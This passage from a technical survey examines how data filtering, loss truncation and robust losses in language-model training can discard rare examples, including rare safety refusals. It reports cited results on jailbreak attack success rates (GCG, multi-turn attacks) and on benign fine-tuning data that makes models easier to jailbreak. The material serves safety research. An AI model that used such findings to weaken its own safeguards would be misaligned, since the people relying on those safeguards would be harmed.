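They propose an explanation that distinguishes knowledge from propensity, a tendency to behave in a certain way. Facts about a pathogen are precise and appear in few documents, so deleting those documents can keep a model from learning the facts. Insulting someone or agreeing to a harmful request requires no special knowledge, and a model can pick up the pattern from a few examples in the prompt. Maini and colleagues had suggested that a model may also need some understanding of harmful behavior to resist it.

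The loss of toxicity recognition that Longpre and colleagues found fits this suggestion. Filtering out harmful text can remove protocols for growing pathogens, which may leave a model unable to help an attacker. It can also remove conversations in which someone manipulates a victim, and the model may then be slower to notice manipulation.

The evidence for the distinction is still limited to one pair of small models, and O'Brien and colleagues caution against assuming that large models would behave the same way. They also note that their biology filter removed a lot of text, which could affect behavior that standard benchmarks don't measure.

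### Harmless-looking examples that weaken safety

Fine-tuning on data labelled safe can still make a model less safe, as Entesari and Fazlyab found. In *DataShield*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) argue that this happens because the training makes the model more compliant in general. They found that the fine-tuned model's internal activity still separated harmful prompts from harmless ones.

The filter measures how far each example pushes the model toward compliance. It averages the model's internal activity over responses that comply with harmful requests and subtracts the average over refusals. The difference is a direction that represents compliance. An example's score is how far its response lies along that direction, compared with the model's state at the end of the prompt.

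Zhang and colleagues drew 10,000 examples from each of two general instruction sets, Alpaca and Dolly, and deleted the 20% with the highest scores. For Llama-3.1-8B, the attack success rates on two sets of harmful requests were:

| Training data and test | Before fine-tuning | All 10,000 examples | Highest-scoring 20% removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca, DirectHarm4 | 11.0% | 61.8% | 32.5% |
| Alpaca, HarmBench | 9.5% | 47.5% | 14.5% |
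| Dolly, DirectHarm4 | 11.0% | 80.5% | 47.0% |
| Dolly, HarmBench | 9.5% | 80.0% | 37.5% |

The filter prevented much of the damage, but every filtered model was still less safe than the original model. The experiment did not include a model trained after removing a random 20% of the data, so some of the benefit could have come from training on less data. In a second experiment that included a random comparison, fine-tuning on the 1,000 highest-scoring Alpaca examples gave an attack success rate of 47.0% on DirectHarm4, compared with 26.3% for 1,000 random examples and 0.8% for the 1,000 lowest-scoring ones.

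That last figure is well below the original model's 11.0%. The model may have become safer, or it may have started refusing more requests of all kinds. The paper reports no over-refusal or usefulness scores that would show which. It also doesn't test optimized attacks, which search for weaknesses in a particular model.

Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026), in *Follow the Gradient*, used better controls. Their filter uses each example's gradient, which describes how training on that example would change the model's parameters. They compared the gradients of all 939,343 examples in Tulu 3, a large fine-tuning set, with those of 43,469 unsafe responses, and deleted the 20% most similar to the unsafe ones. As controls, they instead deleted a random 20% or the 20% that a judge model rated least safe. They trained each version three times.

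The table gives average success rates for an attack called GCG, which adds an optimized string of characters to each harmful request:

| Model | All data | Random 20% removed | Judge's 20% removed | Gradient filter's 20% removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 1.7B | 47.7% | 52.0% | 47.3% | 37.0% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 38.0% | 40.0% | 39.0% | 30.3% |
| Olmo 2 1B | 48.3% | 48.0% | 46.3% | 41.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11.7% | 9.7% | 8.7% | 7.0% |

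The gradient filter did best on all four models. It also lowered the success rate of a multi-turn attack by 3.0 to 6.7 percentage points compared with training on all the data. Over-refusal changed little, falling by up to 3.8 points on three models and rising by 1.6 on the other, so the models did not become safer just by refusing more. These results are good evidence that removing selected examples can improve resistance to adversarial prompts, at least in models of up to 8 billion parameters.

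Removing more data did not always lower the attack success rate. For Llama 3.2 1B, the gradient filter's rate was lowest with 20% of the data removed and rose to 39.0% with 40% removed, slightly above the 38.0% for no filtering. The judge's filter had its lowest rate, 35.0%, with 10% removed and reached 43.0% with 40% removed. Reddy and colleagues suggest that the judge eventually begins deleting harmless-looking data that supports safety. But they did not test removing a random 40% of the data, so the increase may be partly due to having less data of any kind.

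The gradient filter removed about 40% of the examples from WildJailbreak and WildGuardMix, two sources of safety training data, which was twice its overall rate. It deleted a short, correct refusal to help share illegal pornography but kept a longer refusal that steered someone away from organizing a dogfight. The judge also removed many safety examples, 33% from one source and 44% from the other.

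The average attack success rate improved while the filter discarded a large share of the refusals. Discarding them could leave a rare kind of harmful request without any examples of refusals. Reddy and colleagues measured only general safety, not specific harms, so their results can't rule this out.

### Preference pairs

In preference data, the usual target is a pair whose label looks wrong. A developer can check a label by scoring both answers with a reward model and subtracting:

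gap = score of the preferred answer − score of the rejected answer

Most reward models use σ(gap) as the probability that the label is right, where σ is the same function as in DPO. A gap of 0.2 gives a probability of 55%, and a gap of −2 gives 12%.

Developers can delete the pairs with the most negative gaps, where the reward model disagrees strongly with the label. But sometimes the reward model is wrong. Suppose it has learned to favor refusals whenever a prompt contains the word "kill". For the question about killing a Python process, it would give a strongly negative gap to a pair in which the helpful answer is correctly labeled as better. Deleting that pair would remove an example that could teach the model not to over-refuse.

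Another rule deletes the pairs with gaps closest to zero. Many of these are near-ties, where the label was almost random and deleting the pair does the model little harm. But a gap can also be small because the reward model can't score the answers accurately, for instance when they are in a language that was rare in its training data. The filter would then delete the pair even if a speaker of the language could easily tell the refusal from the harmful answer. A developer could check for this by comparing deletion rates across languages and kinds of request.

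A model can learn something unwanted even from correctly labeled data. Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) found in *Anatomy of Post-Training* that preference training on Dolci, a widely used open data set, left a model easier to jailbreak than it had been after supervised fine-tuning. They propose identifying the concepts that distinguish preferred answers from rejected ones, then removing or down-weighting the data that rewards an unwanted concept.

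Researchers tested filtering by planting traits such as overconfidence in 5% of the training data. Removing the tokens that expressed a trait generally made it less common, but for broad traits this was less reliable than alternatives such as correcting the reward directly. A filter can remove a trait only if it can identify the tokens that express it, which is harder when the trait is spread across many words.

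### Disagreement lost in majority votes

Developers often discard some rare judgments before any filter runs, by keeping only the majority's answer when several annotators label the same example. Suppose one in five annotators recognizes a coded insult and labels it harmful, while the rest see nothing wrong with it. If three annotators are chosen at random, the majority label will be "harmful" only about 10% of the time. With five annotators, this falls to about 6%, so hiring more people from the same pool makes the correct label less likely.

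Later cleaning can make this worse. A classifier trained on the majority labels learns to label the insult harmless. If developers then use it to find labelling errors, it may flag the few copies that annotators labelled correctly. Storing the votes, such as "one of five said harmful", would preserve the disagreement and let a developer check who disagreed.

Annotators often disagree about harm. In the study by Deas and colleagues, three native speakers of African American Language judged whether texts were appropriate for a language model to produce and whether they reinforced stereotypes. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, they scored 0.19 on appropriateness and −0.02 on stereotypes. A majority vote on the stereotype question would mostly depend on who was on the panel.

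Annotators' reasons can also conflict. In the audit by Stranisci and colleagues, annotators wanted to remove 41 sentences for treating sex workers as commodities, and to keep 22 others because removing them would make sex workers less visible. Both groups included similar advertisements. A single "harmful" label would not show that deletion also has a downside.

### Which criteria protect rare cases

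Filters that judge text by its words or style are the most likely to remove rare kinds of text from the training data. The C4 word list removed African American Language at almost five times the overall rate, and most of the newer filters that Deas and colleagues tested also tended to remove it disproportionately. A second check that considers context can keep some of the harmless text that the first filter would remove, as the classifier in *Deep Ignorance* did.

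Broad filters for harmful content carry a different risk, because they delete examples a model may need to recognize harm. A narrow filter for dangerous facts also removes rare text, but it is easier to defend because the developer wants the model to do badly on that subject.

Filters based on an example's effect on the model have the best evidence of improving safety, and they don't single out examples for being unusual. In Tulu 3's collection of real chatbot conversations, the gradient filter removed English examples at 1.46 times the rate for other languages. A language filter or an English-trained judge might well have removed other languages at a higher rate than English. But the gradient filter also removed refusals at twice its average rate, so its effect on rare cases depends on which ones matter.

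Deleting preference pairs because a reward model's scores contradict the label, or barely differ between the two answers, protects rare cases only if the model scores those cases accurately. It is most likely to be wrong on the unusual prompts that have the fewest correct labels. Someone who knows the language or subject should therefore review those pairs before deletion.

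## Loss truncation: ignoring the worst-fitted examples during training

Loss truncation selects which examples to ignore as training proceeds, rather than beforehand. Kang and Hashimoto (2020) proposed it in *Improved Natural Language Generation via Loss Truncation* for models that write headlines and other short texts, because human-written training answers often contain facts missing from the source text.

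Their algorithm takes a number c, the fraction of examples to ignore, and has three steps:

1. Train on all the data with the ordinary loss. Kang and Hashimoto call this hotstarting.
2. Record recent losses and find the value that a fraction 1 − c of them fall below. With c = 0.1, this is the 90th percentile. The algorithm recalculates it every 10,000 examples.
3. Continue training, but set the loss of any example above that cut-off to zero, so that it has no effect on the model.

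Hotstarting is necessary because a new model fits everything badly, so its losses don't yet separate good examples from bad ones. It also lets the model learn grammar and style from examples that truncation will later exclude. In the main experiment, hotstarting took up half of the 200,000 training updates. A rare valid example would therefore have some influence on the model before truncation began. Kang and Hashimoto did not test how much of that influence remains after the second half of training.

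### What the mathematical guarantee permits

Ordinary training brings the model's distribution of answers closer to the distribution in the training data by reducing the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between them, which has no upper limit. If the model gives even one answer in the training data a probability close to zero, the loss on that answer becomes very large, so a few strange answers can distort the whole model.

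Kang and Hashimoto wanted to reduce a different gap, the total variation (TV) distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. It ranges from 0 to 1. If a single answer is equally likely to come from the model or the reference data, the best possible detector identifies its source correctly with probability (1 + TV)/2, so a distance of 0.02 means it is right 51% of the time.

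TV distance is hard to minimize directly, so they proved a bound that uses the ordinary loss:

TV² ≤ KL/2 + 2c + c²

The TV distance here is between the model and the full reference distribution, while the KL divergence is measured against the reference distribution after removing a fraction c. Removing that fraction moves the reference distribution by at most c in TV distance. Pinsker's inequality limits the TV distance between the truncated distribution and the model to √(KL/2). The bound follows from adding these two limits, squaring the sum, and using the fact that TV distance never exceeds 1.

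The bound is true whichever fraction c is removed. Dropping the examples with the highest loss is a heuristic for making the KL term small, and the proof doesn't require the dropped examples to be wrong.

Suppose 2% of a developer's safety prompts are harmful requests in a rare encoding, each paired with a correct refusal. A model that matches the reference answers on the other 98% but complies with every encoded request has a TV distance of only 0.02. The distance would be the same if the 2% were typing errors and the model ignored them, so TV distance does not distinguish losing a whole class of refusals from ignoring mistakes.

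The guarantee also weakens quickly as c grows. TV distance can't exceed 1, so the bound guarantees nothing once 2c + c² reaches 1, at a c of about 0.41. The main experiment used c = 0.6. The algorithm defines c as the fraction dropped, but other settings tested were as high as 0.9, which suggests that c may be the fraction kept in the experiments. The bound is 1.56 if 60% of examples were dropped and 0.96 if 40% were, so either way it guarantees almost nothing about that model, and the case for truncation depends on the experimental results.

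### The evidence from headlines

Kang and Hashimoto checked 300 headlines by hand from Gigaword, a large collection of news articles, and found that 35% contained facts that were not in the text the model was given. For example, one headline ended in "Thursday" when the text named no day. The headlines with such facts had an average loss of 34.3, compared with 20.5 for the rest. More than 80% of headlines with a loss above 40 contained such facts.

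This supports using loss as a sign of error in that data set. But up to a fifth of the headlines with the highest losses were valid, and truncation would have dropped them too.

They then compared the trained models. People rated the quality and factual accuracy of the headlines, and a statistical test measured diversity:

| Method | Quality | Diversity | Factual accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, random sampling | 0.58 | 0.98 | 2.96 |
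| Ordinary training, beam search | 0.86 | 0.18 | 3.51 |
| Truncation, random sampling | 0.70 | 0.88 | not rated |
| Truncation, keeping only high-probability headlines | 0.92 | 0.12 | 3.79 |
| Human headlines | – | – | 3.63 |

Beam search looks for the most probable headline instead of sampling one at random. The fourth method samples many headlines and picks one at random from the most probable 10%.

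Headlines generated using truncation and this extra selection step scored higher on factual accuracy than even the human headlines. But the experiment doesn't show how much of the gain came from truncation, because Kang and Hashimoto did not rate truncation alone or apply the same selection step to the ordinary model.

With random sampling, truncation raised quality by 0.12 and lowered diversity by 0.10. The paper describes the loss of diversity as minor, which is reasonable for headlines. In safety training, a similar loss would be an improvement if it made rare harmful answers rarer, but not if it made the model less likely to give refusals that suit unusual requests.

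### When a high loss doesn't mean a wrong answer

*On the Benefits of Fine-Grained Loss Truncation* (Flores and Cohan, 2024) tested the premise on five collections of summaries and simplified texts. The paper counted a reference answer as unsupported if it contained a name, number, date or similar item missing from the source.

Before fine-tuning, supported and unsupported answers had almost the same average loss. After one pass through the data, the unsupported answers had a higher average loss on all five collections, but the two groups still overlapped too heavily for any cut-off to separate them cleanly. In XSum, a set of one-line BBC news summaries, the average loss was 0.049 for unsupported answers and 0.043 for supported ones.

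Some errors are also easy for a model to predict. Many summaries in Cochrane, a collection of medical reviews, included the phrase "The evidence is current to" followed by a date that wasn't in the source. The fine-tuned models learned to write the phrase with incorrect dates. A repeated mistake like this can have a lower loss than a correct answer that appears once, so truncation could keep the mistake and drop the correct answer.

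Flores and Cohan tried a finer-grained version that decides whether to drop an example by adding up the loss only on names, dates and similar items. They reasoned that the loss on ordinary words hides the signal. The table shows the percentage of outputs with at least one unsupported item, from one training run per method:

| Data set | Ordinary training | Loss truncation | Finer-grained truncation |
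|---|---|---|---|
| Cochrane | 69.3% | 42.7% | 20.6% |
| MedEasi | 35.7% | 4.6% | 7.0% |
| ASSET | 17.0% | 14.2% | 6.9% |
| CNN/DailyMail | 68.1% | 58.8% | 61.3% |
| XSum | 76.9% | 72.6% | 75.5% |

Plain truncation helped on every data set, though only slightly on XSum. The finer-grained version did better on two data sets and worse on three. On Cochrane, its summaries also shared much less wording with the reference summaries (the overlap score fell from 37.6 to 21.8).

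Checking directly for unsupported items worked better on CNN/DailyMail. Deleting only the sentences that contained them cut the rate to 32.0% and kept more than 99% of the training examples. The comparison somewhat favors this method because the same kind of check both cleaned the data and scored the outputs. Even so, a developer who can describe an error may not need to use loss as a proxy for it.

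An answer can also have a high loss because it is long. Its loss is normally the sum of the losses on its tokens, which are words or pieces of words. If the model gives every token a probability of 50%, a 10-token answer has a loss of 6.9 and a 500-token answer has a loss of 347.

Ji, Ke and colleagues (2023), in *Tailoring Language Generation Models under Total Variation Distance*, compared loss truncation with ordinary training on three tasks. Truncation slightly improved German-to-English translation, from 34.27 to 34.48 on a standard score, and headline writing, from 35.70 to 35.85. But on WritingPrompts, a collection of short stories, it cut the length of the generated stories by about a quarter, from 511 to 384. Overlap with human stories fell from 27.85 to 19.49, and the share of distinct four-word phrases fell from 84.3% to 76.5%.

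This shortening happened even though Ji and colleagues set truncation to drop only 10% of examples. They attribute it to the loss of long stories, and warn that dropping whole examples can systematically remove particular kinds of data. They were testing truncation as a rival to their own method, which gradually reduces the weight of individual tokens, but they did tune the truncated fraction, and 10% was the best setting they tried.

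Safety data could have the same problem. A careful reply to someone in crisis may be much longer than a one-line refusal, so its total loss could exceed the cut-off even if the model predicts each word fairly well. Dividing the loss by the number of tokens would remove the direct effect of length, but answers that are hard to predict for other reasons could still exceed the cut-off.

### Telling an unsure model from a confident one

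A model may assign the target token a low probability because it spreads probability across many reasonable continuations, or because it strongly favors a different one. The loss is the same in both cases because it depends only on the target token's probability.

Li, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Error Norm Truncation*, use the probabilities of the other tokens to separate the two cases. They treat the model's prediction as a list of probabilities, subtract a list with 1 for the target token and 0 for every other token, and measure the length of the difference:

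error norm = √( (1 − p(target))² + sum of p(other token)² )

A target token with a probability of 1% has a loss of 4.6, however the other 99% is distributed. If 99 other tokens have a probability of 1% each, the error norm is 0.995. If one other token has the full 99%, the norm is 1.40. A cut-off between these values would keep the target token in the first case and drop it in the second.

The researchers marked the unsupported tokens in the same 300 headlines, and the method identified these errors better than loss did. They also tested it on translation from English into four languages. When they discarded 60% of the training sentences, choosing which to discard by error norm gave a translation score 0.88 points higher than choosing by loss and 2.43 points higher than choosing at random.

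Error norm truncation should keep many rare valid examples that the model is unsure about. It is less suitable for safety training, which often aims to change something the model does confidently. Suppose a model assigns 99% probability to beginning its answer to an encoded harmful request with "Sure", and the training example begins with "Sorry". The error norm is close to its maximum, so the method would ignore the token that should correct the model. A more lenient cut-off could keep that token, but would also keep more mistakes in the training data.

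### Retraining on the examples with the smallest losses

Shen and Sanghavi (2018) had used a similar idea outside text generation in *Learning with Bad Training Data via Iterative Trimmed Loss Minimization*. Their method selects a fixed fraction of the data with the lowest losses, retrains the model on that selection, then recalculates every example's loss and selects again. It relies on their observation that models tend to fit clean examples earlier in training than corrupted ones.

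They proved that, for a class of models that includes linear regression, the method gets close to the true relationship even if some of the training outputs are arbitrarily wrong. One condition is that the method keeps a smaller fraction of the examples than the fraction that is clean. If 90,000 of 100,000 examples are clean and the method keeps 85,000, it has to drop at least 5,000 clean ones. Since it drops the examples with the highest losses, these will be the clean examples that the model fits worst.

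Another of their theorems covers data from several groups, each with its own correct relationship between input and output. If the method keeps fewer examples than one group contains, and starts close enough to that group's relationship, it converges toward that relationship alone. For example, if two groups make up 90% and 10% of the data, a method that keeps 80% can learn the larger group's relationship and treat the smaller group's examples as errors, even though they are correct.

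The theorem applies to linear regression with normally distributed inputs, where a single model can't fit two different rules. A neural network may be able to learn both, for example by recognizing which language a request is in. But it has to keep training on the smaller group to do so, which the selection step may prevent.

### Rare classes in medical images

The clearest evidence of this in neural networks comes from image classifiers. The usual approach is small-loss selection, which trains only on the lowest-loss examples in each batch. In Co-teaching, a well-known version, two networks train side by side, and each selects small-loss examples for the other. The developer must estimate how many labels are wrong, and this estimate sets the number of examples to keep.

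Ma, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Real-World Medical Image Classification with Noisy Labels*, tested Co-teaching and nine other methods on seven medical image collections. One was DermaMNIST, which has 10,015 images of skin lesions in seven classes of very different sizes. They replaced about 20% of the training labels with wrong labels that were plausible according to a classifier.

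Co-teaching kept nearly all the correctly labelled images in the largest class. In two other classes, it discarded every correctly labelled image early in training, and its accuracy on those classes was zero. These correctly labelled images had higher losses than most mislabelled images in the whole data set, so any single cut-off that kept them would also have kept most of the mislabelled images.

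The effect on average accuracy varied. The table gives the average over the last five rounds of training:

| Data set | Wrong labels | Ordinary training | Co-teaching | Co-teaching's results by class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PathMNIST, roughly balanced | 20% | 86.0% | 90.5% | Better in every class |
| PathMNIST, made unbalanced | 20% | 82.5% | 87.6% | Worse in the rare classes |
| DermaMNIST | 20% | 80.0% | 73.1% | Zero accuracy in two classes |
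| DermaMNIST | 50% | 55.4% | 65.7% | Better in the largest class, worse in most others |
| DRTiD (real labelling errors) | unknown | 46.4% | 38.3% | Failed completely in two of five classes |

The most useful controlled comparison is between two versions of PathMNIST, a collection of colon tissue images. Ma and colleagues created the unbalanced version by removing images until the most common class had 100 times as many as the rarest. Co-teaching raised the average by about 5 points in both versions. Every class benefited in the balanced version, but in the unbalanced one the rare classes did worse than with ordinary training.

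Training can handle wrong labels without causing this problem. On the same unbalanced data, a method called CDR averaged 87.1% and beat ordinary training in every class. CDR identifies the parameters that matter most for fitting clean data and limits how much the others can change, rather than selecting examples.

On DermaMNIST with 20% wrong labels, average accuracy fell as well, so comparing averages would have revealed a problem. With 50% wrong labels, average accuracy over the last rounds rose by 10 points while most classes got worse. Much of that gain came from avoiding the late stage of training, when a network memorizes wrong labels. If each method had stopped at its best point, the averages would have been almost equal, at 69.6% and 70.1%.

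DRTiD contains photographs of the retina, graded for the severity of diabetic eye disease. The two classes on which Co-teaching failed were the last two of five grades, which appear to be the most severe. Small classes can therefore be the ones where mistakes matter most.

None of these studies of truncation and small-loss selection trained a model to refuse harmful requests, so none measured how truncation affects rare safety failures. The medical results make it plausible that truncation could eliminate a rare kind of refusal. However, a language model may still be able to handle the rare requests using what it learned in pretraining.

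### Separate cut-offs for each class

The simplest fix is to rank losses separately for rare and common examples. Suppose a data set has 9,800 common examples and 200 rare ones, and the rare ones have the highest losses. Dropping the worst 5% overall removes 500 examples, including all 200 rare ones, while dropping the worst 5% within each class removes only 10 rare ones.

The drawback is that a rare class may have more errors than its cut-off removes. If half of the 200 rare examples are mislabelled, at least 90 wrong ones remain. The developer could remove a different fraction of each class, but would first need to estimate each class's error rate, perhaps by having an expert read a sample.

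Ma and colleagues tried a related fix for methods that treat an example as correctly labeled only if the model is confident enough in its label. Because models tend to be less confident about rare classes, the team set the required confidence for each class according to its size. They also softened the labels early in training and added a term to the loss that reduces the influence of wrong labels. Together, these changes raised the average accuracy of a method called DISC from 45.2% to 57.2% on DRTiD, and from 54.0% to 68.5% on a larger retina collection.

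Because they made all three changes at once, the separate thresholds may account for only part of the gain, and the averages don't show how much the rare classes improved. Like two-level tilting, the repair protects only labelled classes, which in safety data could be languages, topics or types of attack.

### Clipping rare tokens in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning can also cut off learning from improbable tokens, by a different mechanism. Training usually makes several updates from each batch of scored answers. To keep these updates from changing the model too much, a common method called proximal policy optimization (PPO) tracks a ratio for each token:

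ratio = probability of the token now / probability when the model wrote the answer

Clipping stops a token in a high-scoring answer from contributing to the updates once its ratio rises above a limit, often 1.2. A token that started at 50% can rise to 60% before clipping begins, but one that started at 1% can only reach 1.2%.

The technical report on MiniMax-M1 (2025), a reasoning model from MiniMax, describes this problem. Words such as "However", "Recheck" and "Wait" often mark the point where a model reconsiders its reasoning, but the starting model rarely used them. The ratios for these words tended to pass the limit after the first update, so the words had no influence on later updates from the same batch. MiniMax's alternative, CISPO, limits each token's weight but never reduces its contribution to zero.

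Clipping and loss truncation both affect improbable tokens, but clipping slows the learning of rare behavior, whereas truncation can prevent it. Truncation ignores an example because its probability is low, and can keep ignoring it for as long as the probability stays low. Clipping depends on how much a token's probability has changed. A rare token in a high-scoring answer contributes normally until its probability has risen by 20%, and it can contribute again when the model writes it in a new batch.

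The delay could still be long. If a refusal to some unusual request depends on a first word with a probability of 1%, and each batch multiplies that probability by 1.2, it takes 22 batches to pass 50%. The model also has to produce the refusal in each of those batches, and at 1% it usually won't unless it writes many answers to the same prompt. MiniMax observed the problem in reasoning tasks, not refusals, so the effect on safety training is still an inference from how clipping works.

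## Robust losses: which ones stop learning from badly fitted examples

A robust loss keeps every example in the training data but changes how strongly each one influences the model. Some cut the influence of a badly fitted example almost to zero, while others leave it nearly unchanged or increase it. Differentiating a loss shows which kind it is, because its slope sets the size of each update.

### From cross-entropy to mean absolute error

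A classifier gives every possible label a score, then converts the scores into probabilities. If p is the probability of the label in the training data, three common losses are:

cross-entropy = −log p

mean absolute error = 1 − p (leaving out a constant factor)

generalized cross-entropy = (1 − p^q) / q, with q above 0 and at most 1

Cross-entropy is the ordinary loss, the same one that SFT uses. Zhang and Sabuncu (2018), in *Generalized Cross Entropy Loss for Training Deep Neural Networks with Noisy Labels*, proposed the generalized version as a compromise between the other two. It approaches cross-entropy as q approaches 0, and equals mean absolute error at q = 1. Its slope with respect to the score of the given label has this size:

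influence = p^q × (1 − p)

For cross-entropy, the influence is 1 − p, so the generalized loss multiplies that by p^q. With q = 0.7, this factor is about 0.04 when p is 1% and 0.93 when p is 90%.

| Probability of the given label | Cross-entropy | Generalized, q = 0.7 | Mean absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.99 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| 10% | 0.90 | 0.18 | 0.09 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.31 | 0.25 |
| 90% | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.09 |

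With cross-entropy, an example whose label the model gives 1% probability has about ten times the influence of one at 90%. With the generalized loss, it has less than half the influence of the 90% example, and with mean absolute error, about a ninth.

A model may still learn a rare example that has only a small influence on each update, but only if training lasts long enough. In a simplified case with two labels and small steps, raising a label's probability from 1% to 50% takes about 19 times as many updates with mean absolute error as with cross-entropy. Starting from 0.1%, it takes about 128 times as many.

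Zhang and Sabuncu also describe a truncated version whose slope is exactly zero below a chosen probability, which they set at 50%. This amounts to loss truncation with a fixed cut-off and, like loss truncation, it works badly on a new model.

### What symmetry guarantees

Researchers call a loss symmetric if, for any prediction, its values for all possible labels add up to the same constant. Mean absolute error is symmetric because the probabilities of the K labels sum to 1, so the losses sum to K − 1. Cross-entropy is not symmetric, because it has no upper limit.

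Symmetry matters when labels are wrong at random. Suppose a fraction η of the labels change to one of the other K − 1 labels, each equally likely. For a symmetric loss, the average over the noisy data is then:

noisy loss = (1 − ηK/(K − 1)) × clean loss + a constant

With ten classes and 40% wrong labels, the multiplier is 0.56. Because it is positive, the model with the lowest loss on the noisy labels also has the lowest loss on the clean labels. This holds as long as fewer than 90% of the labels are wrong. Generalized cross-entropy has a weaker version of this guarantee, which gets stronger as q rises.

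The proof assumes that the chance of an error depends only on an example's true class. It also concerns the best possible model, which training may never reach. Ou and Zhang (2023), in *A Curriculum View of Robust Loss Functions*, showed how large that gap can be by training image classifiers on correct labels:

| Loss | CIFAR-10 test accuracy | CIFAR-100 test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 93.0% | 71.0% |
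| Generalized cross-entropy | 92.8% | 70.1% |
| Mean absolute error | 91.9% | 9.9% |

An untrained classifier gives the correct label a probability of roughly 10% when there are ten classes and 1% when there are 100. At 1%, mean absolute error produced such small updates that the model barely improved before the learning rate fell to zero, and it classified only 10.3% of its training images correctly. Adapting the loss to the number of classes largely fixed the problem.

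Zhang and Sabuncu had seen a milder form of this problem. On CIFAR-100, a network trained with mean absolute error reached 38.3% accuracy after 2,000 passes through the data, while one trained with cross-entropy reached 39.9% after seven passes.

These results show that a robust loss can underfit a whole data set with many classes, but not that it fits the easy classes within a data set at the expense of the hard ones. One experiment suggests the opposite. *Symmetric Cross Entropy for Robust Learning with Noisy Labels* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2019) trained a classifier on CIFAR-10 with 40% of the labels wrong. With ordinary cross-entropy, its best class exceeded 90% accuracy but its worst reached only about 60%. The paper's loss, symmetric cross-entropy, raised the worst class to about 75% and the best to about 95%.

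Symmetric cross-entropy, which is not symmetric in the sense above, adds a term proportional to mean absolute error to ordinary cross-entropy. Badly fitted examples therefore keep all the influence they had under ordinary cross-entropy, and the added term has its greatest effect on examples whose labels the model gives a probability of about 50%. Generalized cross-entropy reduces the influence of badly fitted examples, yet it helped the rare class in the noisy HIV-1 data. When wrong labels are the main obstacle, a robust loss can help the weakest classes most.

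### Improbable tokens in fine-tuning

SFT is a classification task repeated for every token, with the whole vocabulary as the set of labels, so the same losses apply. *On the Generalization of SFT* (Wu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) proposes dynamic fine-tuning (DFT), which multiplies each token's loss by p, the probability the model currently gives that token. DFT treats this multiplier as a constant when computing the gradient, so a token's influence is p × (1 − p), the same as with mean absolute error.

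Wu and colleagues argue that ordinary SFT gives improbable tokens too much influence, which makes the model overfit a few training answers. They fine-tuned five models on 100,000 worked mathematics problems. All five had higher average accuracy with DFT than with ordinary SFT, including Qwen2.5-Math-7B (37.2% versus 23.6%) and Llama-3.2-3B (4.7% versus 3.2%). They also found gains in programming and in mathematics with images.

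The paper contrasts DFT with focal loss, an older method that gives extra weight to badly fitted examples. It argues that large language models overfit more than they underfit, so badly fitted examples should now get less weight.

Whether that is true depends on what the model already knows. Li, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Log Likelihood*, tested the generalized cross-entropy formula on language models and compared tasks by the average probability that a model gave the training answers' tokens before fine-tuning:

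| Task | Average probability before fine-tuning | Better loss |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 0.76 to 0.81 | 1 − p |
| Medical reasoning | about 0.50 | no clear difference |
| Puzzles with letters drawn in text characters | about 0.01 | ordinary cross-entropy |

In mathematics, cross-entropy that skipped every token with a predicted probability below 20% did almost as well as the 1 − p loss on one model and better on another. Llama-3.1-8B averaged 6.5% accuracy with ordinary cross-entropy, 10.6% with 1 − p and 10.3% with the cut-off. Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 22.7%, 36.5% and 38.2%. Most of the benefit of 1 − p therefore seems to come from ignoring improbable tokens. In the puzzles, nearly every correct token was improbable, so a loss that ignored such tokens left the model little to learn from.

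Li, Qiu and colleagues put instruction training in languages with little pretraining data in the same category as the puzzles, because the model starts out knowing little in both cases. One safety data set could contain both extremes, since a model may already give an English refusal a high probability but give a refusal in a rare language or encoding almost none. Using the loss 1 − p for every example could improve the English refusals and neglect the others. This is an inference from results on mathematics, medicine and puzzles, not refusals.

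*A Unifying Lens on Supervised Fine-Tuning Through Target Distribution Design* (2026) calculates the probability toward which each update pushes a token. In ordinary SFT, this target is always 100%. If the loss is multiplied by the token's own probability p, the target is 2p − p², so a token at 1% is pushed toward only about 2%.

*Self-Privileged Fine-Tuning* (2026) proves that DFT eventually puts all the probability on the most common next token in the training data. Suppose 90 of 100 answers to a type of request begin with "Sorry" and ten begin with "Please". Ordinary SFT moves the model toward probabilities of 90% and 10%. DFT in effect maximizes the average probability of the training tokens, which is 82% with that split (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1) but 90% if the model always begins with "Sorry".

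This would be useful if the ten unusual answers were mistakes. But if they were careful replies to people in crisis, and the model could not yet tell those people's messages apart from the rest, it would not learn to give such replies.

Some variants of DFT try to limit this loss. *PriFT* (2026) describes one, Token-Adaptive Loss Reweighting, that keeps the weight of improbable tokens from vanishing. Another, Entropy-Adaptive Fine-Tuning, preserves a token's influence where the model is unsure and reduces it where the model is confident. Like error norm truncation, it is therefore poorly suited to safety training that has to overturn harmful answers the model is confident in.

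### Preference losses compared by slope

Preference losses depend on the margin m, which measures how far the model has moved toward the preferred answer. Four of them are:

DPO = −log σ(m)

conservative DPO = −(1 − ε) × log σ(m) − ε × log σ(−m)

robust DPO = ( −(1 − ε) × log σ(m) + ε × log σ(−m) ) / (1 − 2ε)

sigmoid loss = 1 − σ(m)

Here ε is the developer's estimate of the share of pairs with reversed labels. Conservative DPO treats each label as probably right but possibly reversed. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, designed robust DPO so that random reversals cancel out on average. Differentiating each loss gives the influence of a pair:

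- **DPO:** σ(−m)
- **Conservative DPO:** σ(−m) − ε
- **Robust DPO:** σ(−m) + ε/(1 − 2ε)
- **Sigmoid loss:** σ(m) × σ(−m)

With ε = 0.1, this works out as follows:

| Margin | DPO | Conservative DPO | Robust DPO | Sigmoid loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | 0.993 | 0.893 | 1.118 | 0.007 |
| −2 | 0.881 | 0.781 | 1.006 | 0.105 |
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.400 | 0.625 | 0.250 |
| 2 | 0.119 | 0.019 | 0.244 | 0.105 |
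| 5 | 0.007 | −0.093 | 0.132 | 0.007 |

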